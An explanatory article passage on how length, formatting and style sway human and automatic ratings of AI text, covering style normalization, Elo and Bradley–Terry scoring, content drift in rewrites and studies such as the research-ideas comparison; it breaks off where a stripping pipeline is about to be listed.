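# Style normalization, length matching and separate rating dimensions in human evaluation of AI text

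## Surface cues, and how the error they cause is measured

In human evaluation of AI text, people judge answers written by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers and companies use the judgments to rank and train these systems. A person comparing two answers quickly notices their length, layout and tone, but checking their claims takes time and often outside knowledge, so an answer can win because of these surface features. Several evaluation designs try to limit this effect. Style normalization rewrites all answers into one common style before raters see them. Length matching pairs answers of nearly equal length. With separate rating dimensions, raters judge named qualities, such as accuracy and fluency, one at a time. Other designs hide the formatting or correct the finished ranking statistically.

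### How people rate AI text

The simplest rating is a single score, for which the rater places one answer on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical scale that runs from 1 ("very poor: incorrect or unhelpful") to 5 ("excellent: correct, clear, and notably helpful"). The top grade mixes what an answer says with how it reads. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a survey in which 56% of studies of generated text used such scales. It also cites work by Belz and Kow, who found that raters agree little with one another on these scales and that asking for a preference instead reduces the disagreement.

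In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", or on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website now named Arena. A visitor types any question, reads the answers of two anonymous systems side by side, votes, and only then learns the systems' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose comparisons because they could not hold a large crowd to one grading standard. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. Anonymity keeps a system's reputation from affecting the vote, but voters still see every feature of the text.

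The votes produce a public ranking, and developers also use votes of this kind to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a "reward model" that predicts their choices, and a training procedure adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a higher predicted reward. If raters prefer long answers or bold type, training can make the model produce more of both. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that data collectors have to watch for.

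In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 46% used automatic judges, which are language models instructed to grade other models' output. How these judges react to length or layout is a separate question from how people react.

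### When a preference is an error

A surface cue is a feature of presentation, such as length, markup, tone or spelling, that a rater notices without checking the content. Substance is an answer's claims, reasoning and coverage. A cue-driven error is a wrong judgment about substance caused by a surface cue.

Suppose someone asks what year the Suez Canal opened. Answer A is one sentence, "It opened in 1869." Answer B has a heading, gives the year as 1859 in bold, and adds an accurate bulleted list of the canal's builder, its length and the two seas it joins. B's date is wrong, but it looks right to anyone who half remembers it, because work on the canal began in 1859. A rater who votes for B because it looks thorough makes a cue-driven error. A rater who votes for B because they believe the 1859 date is also wrong, but changing the layout would not correct that error.

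Some features, such as references, combine substance and surface cues. A reference that supports a claim is part of an answer's substance, but the number of references is a cue. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study of human evaluators, raters tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

Not every vote for the longer answer is an error, though. A patient has good reason to prefer an answer that names four side effects of a medicine to a shorter one that names two. Gehrmann and colleagues report that longer summaries are rated as more informative, and they pass on a suggestion to correct for length. Part of that correlation may come from raters correctly noticing that the longer summaries held more information. Lambert takes a similar view of Starling Beta, a 2024 chatbot that rose ten places in Arena after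 preference training. Its answers had grown longer, and he judges that the extra length helped the raters. This is an expert's reading of one case, and he offers no measurement to support it.

Formatting can help too. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, cite a meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies with 12,201 participants. Headings, emphasis and similar signals helped learners remember and apply more, and lowered the mental effort they reported. However, the participants were learning from teaching material, which is a different task from voting on two rival answers.

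A correlation between a surface cue and votes doesn't show whether the cue misled voters. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and found that bold type was associated with winning. They give two explanations that fit equally well: presentation may sway users regardless of content, or stronger systems may write clearer structure as part of a better answer. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary the presentation while keeping the content fixed. To call the resulting votes errors, the experimenter also needs a source other than those votes to establish which answer is right. Where a cue does accompany better content, a hurried rater who follows it will often be right, so removing it could lower accuracy.

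### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model is a formula that turns many pairwise choices into one strength score per system. If system A has strength $\xi_A$ and system B has strength $\xi_B$, the probability that A wins a comparison is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the strengths matters. The analyst looks for the set of strengths under which the recorded votes are most probable, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side. Leaderboards tend to print the result on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The conversion is $R = R_0 + 400\,\xi/\ln 10$, where the starting value $R_0$ is arbitrary (1000 in some work, 1500 in other work). On this scale the same probability reads

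$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

If system A beats system B in 75 of 100 comparisons, its odds against B are 3 to 1, which gives a difference in strength of ln 3, or 1.10, and a lead of 191 Elo points. If B beats system C in 60 of 100, its odds are 1.5 to 1, which gives a difference of 0.41 and a lead of 70 points. Together, the two leads put A 261 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 82 of 100 comparisons with C, although the two have never been compared directly. If B and C are equally good on substance, and B won its 60 votes only through its headings and bullet points, B still gets the same 70-point lead it would have got by winning those votes for being right more often.

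Elo's original method updates the scores after every game using $R' = R + K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the result (1, 0.5 or 0), $E$ is the probability that the formula gave beforehand, and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K = 32$, a win between two equally rated systems raises the winner's score by 16 points and lowers the loser's by 16. The final scores can depend on the order of the games, as *SciArena* (2025) notes, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once. Chiang and colleagues switched Chatbot Arena from Elo to Bradley–Terry because Bradley–Terry gives better statistical estimates. It is also the usual model of how raters choose between two answers in RLHF, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

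In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested answers like the Suez pair. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited the answers by hand. Some versions were correct, while others contained deliberate factual errors or the language mistakes of an English learner, and each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Crowd workers compared all the versions, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200 pairs.

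The crowd's votes gave the long answers with several major errors 1025 Elo points and the short correct answers 970. By the formula above, that 55-point lead gives the wrong answer an expected score of 58%, with ties counted as half. The experts' votes reversed the order, with 892 for the long wrong answers and 1029 for the short correct ones, which gives the correct answer an expected score of 69%. The comparison is weaker because the short answers also said less, so some crowd workers may have been rewarding coverage, and because the experts' scores rest on few games, as few as 28 for some versions. Even so, a ranking based on the crowd's votes would place the system with the major errors higher.

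### The share of error removed

To compare designs, one needs to know how much of the damage each of them repairs. That takes three measurements of accuracy, meaning the proportion of pairs in which raters pick the answer that is in fact correct: accuracy with the cue present ($a_{\text{cue}}$), with no cue ($a_{\text{none}}$), and under the new design ($a_{\text{new}}$). The share of error removed is the part of the accuracy lost to the cue that the design wins back:

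$$\text{share of error removed} = \frac{a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{cue}}}{a_{\text{none}} - a_{\text{cue}}}$$

Suppose raters pick the correct answer in 80 of 100 pairs when both answers look alike, but in only 55 when the wrong answer is more polished. The cue therefore reduces correct choices by 25. If a new design raises the 55 to 70, it recovers 15 of those 25, for a score of (70 − 55) / (80 − 55) = 60%. A design that left raters at 55 would score zero, and one that lowered them to 50 would score −20% because it added errors.

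The ratio has the same form as "performance gap recovered", which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to measure how much of a strong model's ability survives when a weaker model supplies its training labels. It also has the same weaknesses. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid when the baseline already beats the ceiling. For surface cues, this happens when the cue makes raters more accurate. There is then no cue-driven loss to recover, so the ratio is meaningless.

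The share also excludes errors from other sources. In the example, raters without any cue still miss 20 pairs in 100, perhaps because they lack the knowledge. The new design therefore removes 60% of the error due to the cue but cuts total wrong choices by only one third, from 45 to 30.

Small trials make the figure very uncertain because it is one noisy difference divided by another. If each of the three accuracies in the example came from its own 100 pairs, a 95% interval around the 60% would run from roughly 17% to just over 100%. With 1,000 pairs for each, it would still run from about 46% to 74%.

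### Three kinds of evidence

Many evaluations of a design do not provide the three accuracies and instead report a manipulation check or a shift in ratings. A manipulation check tests whether the cue is gone, for example whether the answers now have equal length or whether raters can still tell which system wrote which text. A shift in ratings shows that judgments changed once the design was in place. Only an accuracy test shows whether that change brought judgments closer to the truth and so reduced error.

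A design can change many votes without making them more accurate overall. If it changes 30 votes in 100, 15 from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, the ranking may look quite different, but accuracy stays the same and the share of error removed is zero. A rewrite that evens out the style but drops a key fact could produce this result and still pass a manipulation check on style.

In the Compar:IA analysis, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how the ranking would look if all systems used equal amounts of formatting. As intended, the more a system normally formatted its answers, the further its score fell, with a correlation of −0.98. When they also adjusted for length and wording, 36 of 116 systems moved by ten ranks or more. They then compared the rankings with capability tests that involve no votes. For the 38 systems they could match to the broadest of these, the Epoch Capabilities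 Index, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after the formatting adjustment and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences are within the margin of error. The full adjustment changed the ranking considerably, but there was no sign that it brought the ranking closer to capability, and the researchers caution that such movement does not validate the adjustment. This comparison is indirect, because a system's general capability is not the same as the correctness of the particular answers people voted on.

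A direct accuracy test needs an answer key. Researchers can plant errors, as Wu and Aji did, use questions with known answers, or pay experts to check each claim. Gehrmann and colleagues point out, in connection with summaries, that planted errors rarely resemble the errors real systems make. A request for a poem or personal advice may have no answer key, in which case researchers can't compute the share of error removed.

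An evaluator can intervene in four ways. The first is to change the text before raters see it, by rewriting every answer in a common style or removing the formatting. The second is to leave the text alone and balance the pairs, so that the longer answer is correct in some pairs and incorrect in others. The third is to correct the vote totals afterward. The fourth is to ask raters about correctness and style separately, although the two ratings can still influence each other through the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to affect ratings of single qualities.

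## Rewriting answers into a common style

Style normalization is the most direct way to keep style from affecting a judgment. A person or a language model rewrites the wording and layout of every answer in a common style but keeps the claims, so raters who still prefer one answer should be responding to its substance. The rewrite must remove surface cues without changing the meaning, which is difficult because a more thorough rewrite is more likely to alter a claim by accident. Researchers call these accidental changes content drift.

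### The research-ideas study

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used style normalization to compare research proposals from people with proposals from a language model. All the proposals concerned new ways of prompting language models. Forty-nine researchers were each paid $300 to write one proposal within ten days. An automated system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI proposals. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates, expanded the remaining 200 or so into proposals, and ranked them.

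Reviewers saw three sets of 49 proposals: human proposals, the AI proposals that the system ranked highest, and AI proposals that the first author picked by hand. Seventeen proposals were in both AI sets.

The researchers first matched the proposals by topic. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as reducing factual errors or improving computer code, and the system then produced a proposal on the same topic. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds safety research dull might give the system lower scores merely because it proposed more safety research.

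Next, the people and the system filled in the same template, with fields for the title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. Everyone received the same worked example. A template like this evens out coverage as well as layout, because it includes fields for practical details that some authors would otherwise leave out.

A language model then rewrote every proposal. Its prompt presented the text as a student's idea and supplied a second proposal whose format and vocabulary the model should copy. The model could change wording, punctuation, capitals, line breaks and bullet points, and it had to replace informal phrases with academic ones. Much of the prompt dealt with layout, telling the model to number the sections from 1 to 6, indent nested bullets with tabs, and turn the fallback plan into a single paragraph. The prompt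 also listed things to keep, including every section, every bracketed example, every mention of a data source, and the names of models, datasets and methods. The model had to leave the section on the proposed method mostly unchanged.

Two of the instructions still changed content. One told the model to update any mention of Claude or LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, to the latest version. This removes a possible clue to the author but slightly alters the planned experiment. The other told it to delete citations that consisted only of a number and keep those that named an author. Deleting references can remove substance as well as a surface cue.

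Si and colleagues ran a source-guessing test to check whether experts could still tell the AI proposals from the human ones after the rewriting. The experts were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers describe this test as small-scale, which limits how precisely it can measure the experts' success rate. If it consisted of 20 guesses, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true success rate between 27% and 73%. Experts who could identify the author 65% of the time would still score 50% or lower in about one in eight such tests. With 100 guesses, the range would narrow to between 40% and 60%.

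Surface cues can also still affect ratings after the texts pass a source-guessing test, because a reviewer can prefer the longer of two proposals without suspecting that a machine wrote it. The human proposals averaged 902 words and the system's top-ranked ones averaged 1,186, nearly a third more. The rewriter couldn't close this gap because its instructions prohibited adding or removing details. Regenerating answers to a target length is a separate design with its own problems.

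Finally, the first author checked that the rewrite of every human proposal had kept its content. This was a sensible precaution that many evaluators would skip because it takes so long. But only one person did the check, and he knew that the proposals were human and, as the team disclosed, had expected the AI ideas to win. A second checker who didn't know the proposals were human would have made the result more convincing.

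### Ratings of proposals and of finished projects

Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. They scored novelty from 1 to 10, where 5 meant an idea differed too little from earlier work to justify a new paper and 6 meant it probably differed enough. Human proposals averaged 4.84, the system's top-ranked proposals 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. The difference remained when Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each proposal first, and when they compared only scores given by the same reviewer. Human proposals scored slightly higher on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

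Reviewers often disagreed with one another. The researchers split the reviewers of each proposal into two halves, used one half to find the best and worst quarters of the proposals, and checked how often the other half agreed. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2021, a large AI conference, scored 66% on the same measure.

Every proposal went through the rewriter before review, and no reviewers rated the originals, so the study can't show how much the rewriting changed the ratings. Si and colleagues suspected that people write in a more engaging and informal tone than the system does. The rewriting may have lowered the human proposals' ratings if reviewers enjoy that tone, or raised them if reviewers find it unprofessional.

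To measure the effect of rewriting, the researchers would have had to give the originals to one group of reviewers and the rewrites to another. Even then, they could not have computed what share of the error rewriting removed, because there are no correct novelty scores to compare the ratings with.

Their next study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), came closer to one. In it, 43 researchers turned proposals from the first study into finished projects. The team assigned 19 human and 24 AI ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher ran the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, which took 103 hours on average. They could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

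| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, as papers | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, as papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because none of the differences between the finished projects is statistically significant when each idea counts once.

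If the finished projects are a better guide to an idea's worth, reviewers had overrated the AI proposals even though the proposals shared one style. This was partly because they had to guess how the experiments would turn out. One AI proposal excited them because it included a planned evaluation by native speakers of several languages. The person who carried it out used an automatic judge instead, and a reviewer of the paper then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Changing the proposal's style would not have removed the plan's appeal, because the plan was part of the content. Planned human evaluations were replaced in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the overall finding.

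Some of the decline could still come from style. The people who carried out the ideas also wrote the papers, so any of the AI system's phrasing that had survived the first rewrite probably disappeared at this stage. Reviewers of the papers saw new text and new evidence at the same time, so the follow-up cannot show which one lowered the scores.

### How rewriting changes meaning

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models preserve the meaning of text they edit. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku then revised the same first drafts under five kinds of instruction, including general improvement, "minimal edits" and grammar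 corrections only.

To measure the changes, the researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The students' own revisions shifted the embeddings slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction. This larger shift was greatest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but it also appeared with minimal and grammar-only edits.

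One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's premise so that it no longer supports the conclusion. A rater who penalised the essay for bad logic would be penalising an error that the edit introduced.

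In the experiment's main runs, the models received the expert's comments, which covered content, along with the instruction to correct only grammar, so some changes may be attempts to follow the expert's advice. This probably doesn't explain every change, since Abdulhai and colleagues report that the comments tended to limit the models' shared drift, and that emotional language increased even more without the comments. An evaluator's prompt for style normalization would contain no such comments, so the drift may differ in size there.

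van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, came to a more reassuring conclusion about content. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories under three different prompts, which produced 2,700 rewrites. On 13 measures of style, all three models moved the stories in the same direction, with fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Embeddings of the originals and rewrites remained close. On a scale where identical texts score 1, GPT-5.4 had the highest average similarity, at 0.90, while Claude reached 0.85 and Gemini 0.84. Randomly paired stories scored 0.22. From this, van Nuenen concludes that the models changed mainly form and left the content alone.

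Both studies used the same embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, for these measurements, so the embedding model doesn't explain their disagreement. But Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' edits with a student's revision of the same essay, while van Nuenen compared each rewrite with unrelated stories. The second test is much easier to pass, because a rewrite can be far closer to its original than to a random story and still change more than a careful human editor would. Essays that argue for a conclusion may also be easier to distort than stories about events.

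Neither measurement shows whether a particular claim survived the rewriting. Embeddings depend on vocabulary as well as meaning, so a change of style alone can lower the similarity score, while reversing a comparison may barely affect it. Si and colleagues used the same embedding model to find duplicate ideas, and it was coarse enough to give a similarity of 0.77 to two different proposals for estimating a language model's uncertainty. Both borrowed the idea of superposition from quantum physics, but one had the model answer as several experts at once, and the other assigned amplitudes to competing interpretations and combined them. A reviewer could reasonably prefer either method. Rewriting could therefore change things that matter to a rater even when the average similarity is 0.84 or 0.90.

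Some changes that van Nuenen counts as style would also matter in an evaluation. The rewritten stories used words such as "because" less often and had more abstract statements in place of explicit reasons. This may only change the voice of a personal story, but removing a reason from a medical or mathematical answer removes part of its substance.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) cites work by Sourati and colleagues in which writing styles became less varied on Reddit and in scientific journals. This loss of individual style is bad for writers and readers but useful to an evaluator who wants all answers to look alike. However, a drop in the variety of style across thousands of texts does not show whether any one of them kept its meaning.

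In the story rewrites, the choice of model and prompt affected how much of the original style remained. When van Nuenen tried to match rewritten stories to their originals by style alone, the success rate was 14.3% for GPT-5.4's rewrites and close to chance for Claude's and Gemini's. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes in style by 32%, so a more cautious prompt leaves more stylistic cues in place. Averaged over the measures, the size of the change ranged from 0.60 to 1.45 standard deviations across models, so an evaluator who used one model for some answers and another for the rest would introduce a new difference in style.

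### Checking a rewrite for drift

The simplest check is for a person to read the source and the rewrite side by side, as the first author did in the research-ideas study. But readers tend to skim when two texts are nearly identical, so they can easily miss a reversed comparison or a missing "perhaps".

A claim list makes the comparison more systematic. The checker breaks the source into single claims, ideally before seeing the rewrite, then looks for each claim in the rewrite and marks it as kept, changed or missing. The self-driving passage from Abdulhai and colleagues would give this result:

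| Claim in the student's text | Counterpart after the grammar edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing in the cars would cause lingering tension | Phasing them in would cause tension | Nearly unchanged |
| The benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks | The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits | Reversed |
| America is perhaps not ready | America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently | More certain, with a new condition |

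The edited version also adds a claim the student never made, that the transition would last until production costs fall, and this list would miss it. To catch additions, the checker also has to take each claim in the rewrite and look for it in the source. This is called back-comparison, and it matters because language models often fill in details that seem to be missing.

In an evaluation of correctness, the most damaging change a rewriter can make may be to correct an error. If an answer dates the Suez Canal's opening to 1859 and the rewriter changes the year to 1869, raters will credit the original system with a fact it got wrong. Checkers therefore have to confirm that the rewriter kept the original errors as well as the correct claims. If the evaluators have an answer key, they can mark every answer as right or wrong before and after rewriting and count how many marks changed.

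Each comparison contains two rewritten answers, so if the rewriter alters the substance of 5% of answers, independently, it affects almost 10% of pairs. When two systems are close in quality, that could change which one wins. The evaluator can correct faulty rewrites by hand or drop the affected pairs, but dropping them may favour one system. For instance, if the rewriter alters long, technical answers more often, more of those answers will be excluded from the comparison, and one system may write more of them than the other.

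A research team can check 49 rewritten proposals individually, but a public arena with hundreds of thousands of votes would have to rely on samples or automatic checks. Removing bold type and headings by fixed rules takes much less work and doesn't alter the words, but it leaves tone and phrasing unchanged.

Even when a rewrite preserves an answer's content exactly, raters judge a text that no user will receive. If a chatbot explains difficult things unusually clearly, its users benefit, but rewriting every answer into one style hides this advantage. An evaluator who cares about clarity therefore has to measure it separately on the original answers.

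### Why both answers have to be rewritten

Rewriting only the answer with the more attractive style replaces one difference in style with another. The rewriter leaves traces of its own, such as favourite words, smoother grammar and a more formal tone, and only one of the two answers then has them.

*AI is Misled by GenAI*, by Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, tested how rewriting only the models' answers affected automatic creativity scores. Seven language models and 30 people suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, and four automatic tools, with no human raters, scored the answers for originality. The models' answers scored 1.46 standard deviations higher than the human ones. After the researchers made the models' answers less wordy, the gap fell to 0.80.

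Wordiness probably accounts for part of that 45% reduction. But the rewording changed the models' answers and not the human ones, so the reduction also includes any other effects it had, such as cutting a detail that had made an idea original. The remaining lead of 0.80 may not reflect better ideas either, because the scorers may respond to other features of style.

When the aim is to compare two systems, it is usually enough to rewrite both answers once with the same model and prompt. The rewriter then leaves traces in both answers, and these roughly cancel. They may not cancel completely if one system already writes in the rewriter's style, because its answers will change little while the other system's answers will be heavily revised, with more risk of changing their meaning.

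Measuring how strongly a surface cue affects scores takes an additional step. Suppose a researcher rewrites an answer to remove its headings, then subtracts the new score from the old one to find how many points the headings added. The difference mixes the effect of the headings with the effect of the rewriting, because only the new answer carries traces of the rewriter.

Reber and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution in *RATE*, a method for reward models that rewrites each answer twice. If an answer has headings, the first rewrite removes them and the second restores them. Both rewrites carry the rewriter's traces, so subtracting one's score from the other's largely cancels the effect of those traces.

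In symbols, let $R(x, y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. Let $W = 1$ for an answer with headings and $W = 0$ for one without, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be the result of rewriting $y$ so that $W = w$. For the $n_1$ answers that had headings to begin with, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1}\Big[R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big]$$

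The $n_0$ answers without headings go through the same process in the opposite order:

$$\hat\tau_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0}\Big[R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big]$$

The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{n_1\hat\tau_1 + n_0\hat\tau_0}{n_1+n_0}$$

Suppose an answer with headings scores 7.0. A rewrite that removes the headings scores 6.8, and a second rewrite that restores them scores 7.4. The single rewrite gives an estimated heading effect of 7.0 − 6.8 = 0.2 points, while the double rewrite gives 7.4 − 6.8 = 0.6. The first estimate is lower because the rewriter also polished the answer, which added 0.4 points and offset most of the loss from removing the headings.

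For an answer that starts without headings, the polish inflates the measured effect of headings instead. Suppose the answer scores 5.0, then 5.9 after a rewrite that adds headings, and 5.4 after a second rewrite that removes them. The single rewrite puts the effect at 0.9 points (5.9 − 5.0), and the double rewrite puts it at 0.5 (5.9 − 5.4). If three quarters of a collection resemble the earlier answer and one quarter resemble this one, the average effect is about 0.38 points with single rewrites and about 0.58 with double rewrites.

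The method assumes that the second rewrite adds no polish. If added polish raised the first answer's score by another 0.1 points, the estimate for that answer would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. Content drift does less harm in the first rewrite than in the second, because a fact lost in the first is missing from both versions being compared. A fact lost or added in the second rewrite changes only one version and distorts the result. The method measures only how strongly headings affect scores and can't show whether the higher or lower score was right.

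In principle, the formula works equally well with human ratings in place of $R$, but enough ratings are harder to collect. A reward model can score thousands of texts within minutes, each independently of the others. A person who has just read one version of an answer will recognise the other, so different people have to rate the two versions. Ratings also vary a lot between people. Novelty scores in the research-ideas study had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. With that much variation, detecting an effect of 0.6 points four times out of five takes roughly 140 independent ratings of each kind of version.

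### Tests on automatic judges

Experiments with automatic judges can include far more versions of a text than human studies can. They also help separate the errors that rewriting might fix from those it can't, though the results may not hold for people.

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models graded scientific ideas from 600 conference papers. Each idea had 15 versions, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the variants. Some variants changed only the presentation, for instance by making the claims sound more confident or describing a grand vision. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information.

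To measure sensitivity to style, the researchers began with the score difference between a styled version and a plain one, and subtracted the difference between an ordinary paraphrase and the same plain version. With $J$ as the judge's score, the plain version drops out of the formula:

$$\big|(J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{paraphrase}} - J_{\text{plain}})\big| = \big|J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{paraphrase}}\big|$$

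This leaves a comparison between two rewritten texts, for the same reason as in the double rewrite. Their scores differed by 0.566 points on average. This probably overstates style bias somewhat, because the average ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation in the judge's scores adds to it. Some of the difference could also reflect content, since the "verbose" version may add detail to an idea.

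The judges' greater weakness was recognising substance. They scored the better version of an idea higher in only 50.4% of pairs, with ties counted as failures. Some of these pairs compared plain versions with and without extra information, so the weaker text had no persuasive style to mislead the judges. Rewriting all the ideas in one style would do little to help a judge that misses such differences.

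Ji and colleagues trained a small helper program to identify each text's style and warn the judges about it, without altering the ideas. With these warnings, the judges picked the better version in 75.9% of pairs. They preferred a sound idea in plain language to a weak one in persuasive language 89.9% of the time, up from 55.4%. But the average effect of style on scores fell only from 0.566 to 0.501. The helper was trained to recognise the kinds of style used in the test, so it may work less well on other text.

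Mathematics grading allows a more direct test of rewriting, because human experts can supply the correct marks. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 solutions by high-school students and had four language models grade them. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two most accurate judges, was off by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' solutions, but on only 12.8% of solutions language models wrote to the same problems. Two human graders gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

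Students write less tidily than language models do, so style might have explained the judge's grading errors. The researchers took 72 student solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points, rewrote them in a standard format while preserving their logic, and had the judge grade them again. The judge still misgraded 64 of them (88.9%) by at least two points and gave only two exactly the right mark.

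Even the small improvement may overstate what the rewriting achieved. The researchers selected solutions that the judge had just graded inaccurately, and it would probably have graded some of them better on a second attempt without any rewriting. In an earlier analysis of Gemini's worst errors, the most common type was giving partial credit for reasoning that the student had not shown. Tidying a solution doesn't add the missing reasoning, so the judge still has to notice that it is missing.

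## Hiding formatting, citations and style words

Evaluators can also remove surface cues with fixed rules. For example, a rule might delete the asterisks that mark bold type or turn curved quotation marks into straight ones. Unlike a rewriting model, such rules don't rephrase the text. But some formatting carries meaning, and deleting it can make a correct answer wrong.

### Formatting and human votes

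*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted formatting features in 49,865 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers that people had voted on.

| Feature | Share of preferred answers with it | Share of rejected answers with it | Of all answers with it, share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 7.61% | 4.54% | 63% |
| Lists | 38.84% | 31.67% | 55% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.52% | 15.77% | 54% |
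| Emojis | 0.73% | 0.62% | 54% |
| Affirmative phrases such as "Sure" | 7.30% | 6.45% | 53% |
| Links | 1.20% | 1.08% | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For bold type it is 7.61 / (7.61 + 4.54), or 63%. A feature unrelated to the votes would score 50%. The figures somewhat understate the association, because a pair in which both answers use bold type always adds one winner and one loser.

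The evidence on emojis and links is weak. Zhang and colleagues list both among human preferences in their abstract, but say in their results that people do not share GPT-4's preference for them. Emojis appeared in only about 364 preferred answers and 309 rejected ones, and a gap that small could be due to which systems used emojis.

Length may explain part of the larger differences. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, and a longer answer has more room for a list.

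To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers with each feature, removed the feature, and had automatic judges compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 80% of pairs and the plain version in 1%, and called the rest ties. It preferred the version with emojis in 73.5% of pairs and never preferred the one without. Lists had less effect: it preferred the version with them in 44.5% of pairs and called 53% ties. Other judges had different preferences. ArmoRM, a reward model, chose the version with bold type 98% of the time but the version with links only 27% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test with people.

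They also give examples in which formatting reversed GPT-4's choice between two different answers. One question was about the length of a building's shadow. Both answers gave the correct length, 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the second for its more rigorous working. When bold type was added to the first answer, GPT-4 switched to that one. In another example, the formatted version also lacks a sentence that the plain version has, so the two differ in content as well as layout.

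### A stripping pipeline

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) published a complete set of stripping rules, which they designed for training software to detect AI-written text. No raters judged the stripped versions, and the two people who checked a sample of the texts read them with their original typography.

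In one study, 23 versions of language models rewrote 4,000 scientific abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The human abstracts had passed through publishing databases that use plain characters, with straight quotation marks and two hyphens for a dash, while the models produced curved quotation marks and proper dashes. A detector could have learned to recognise the databases' typography instead of human writing, and a rater could be misled in the same way.

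The program works in this order:

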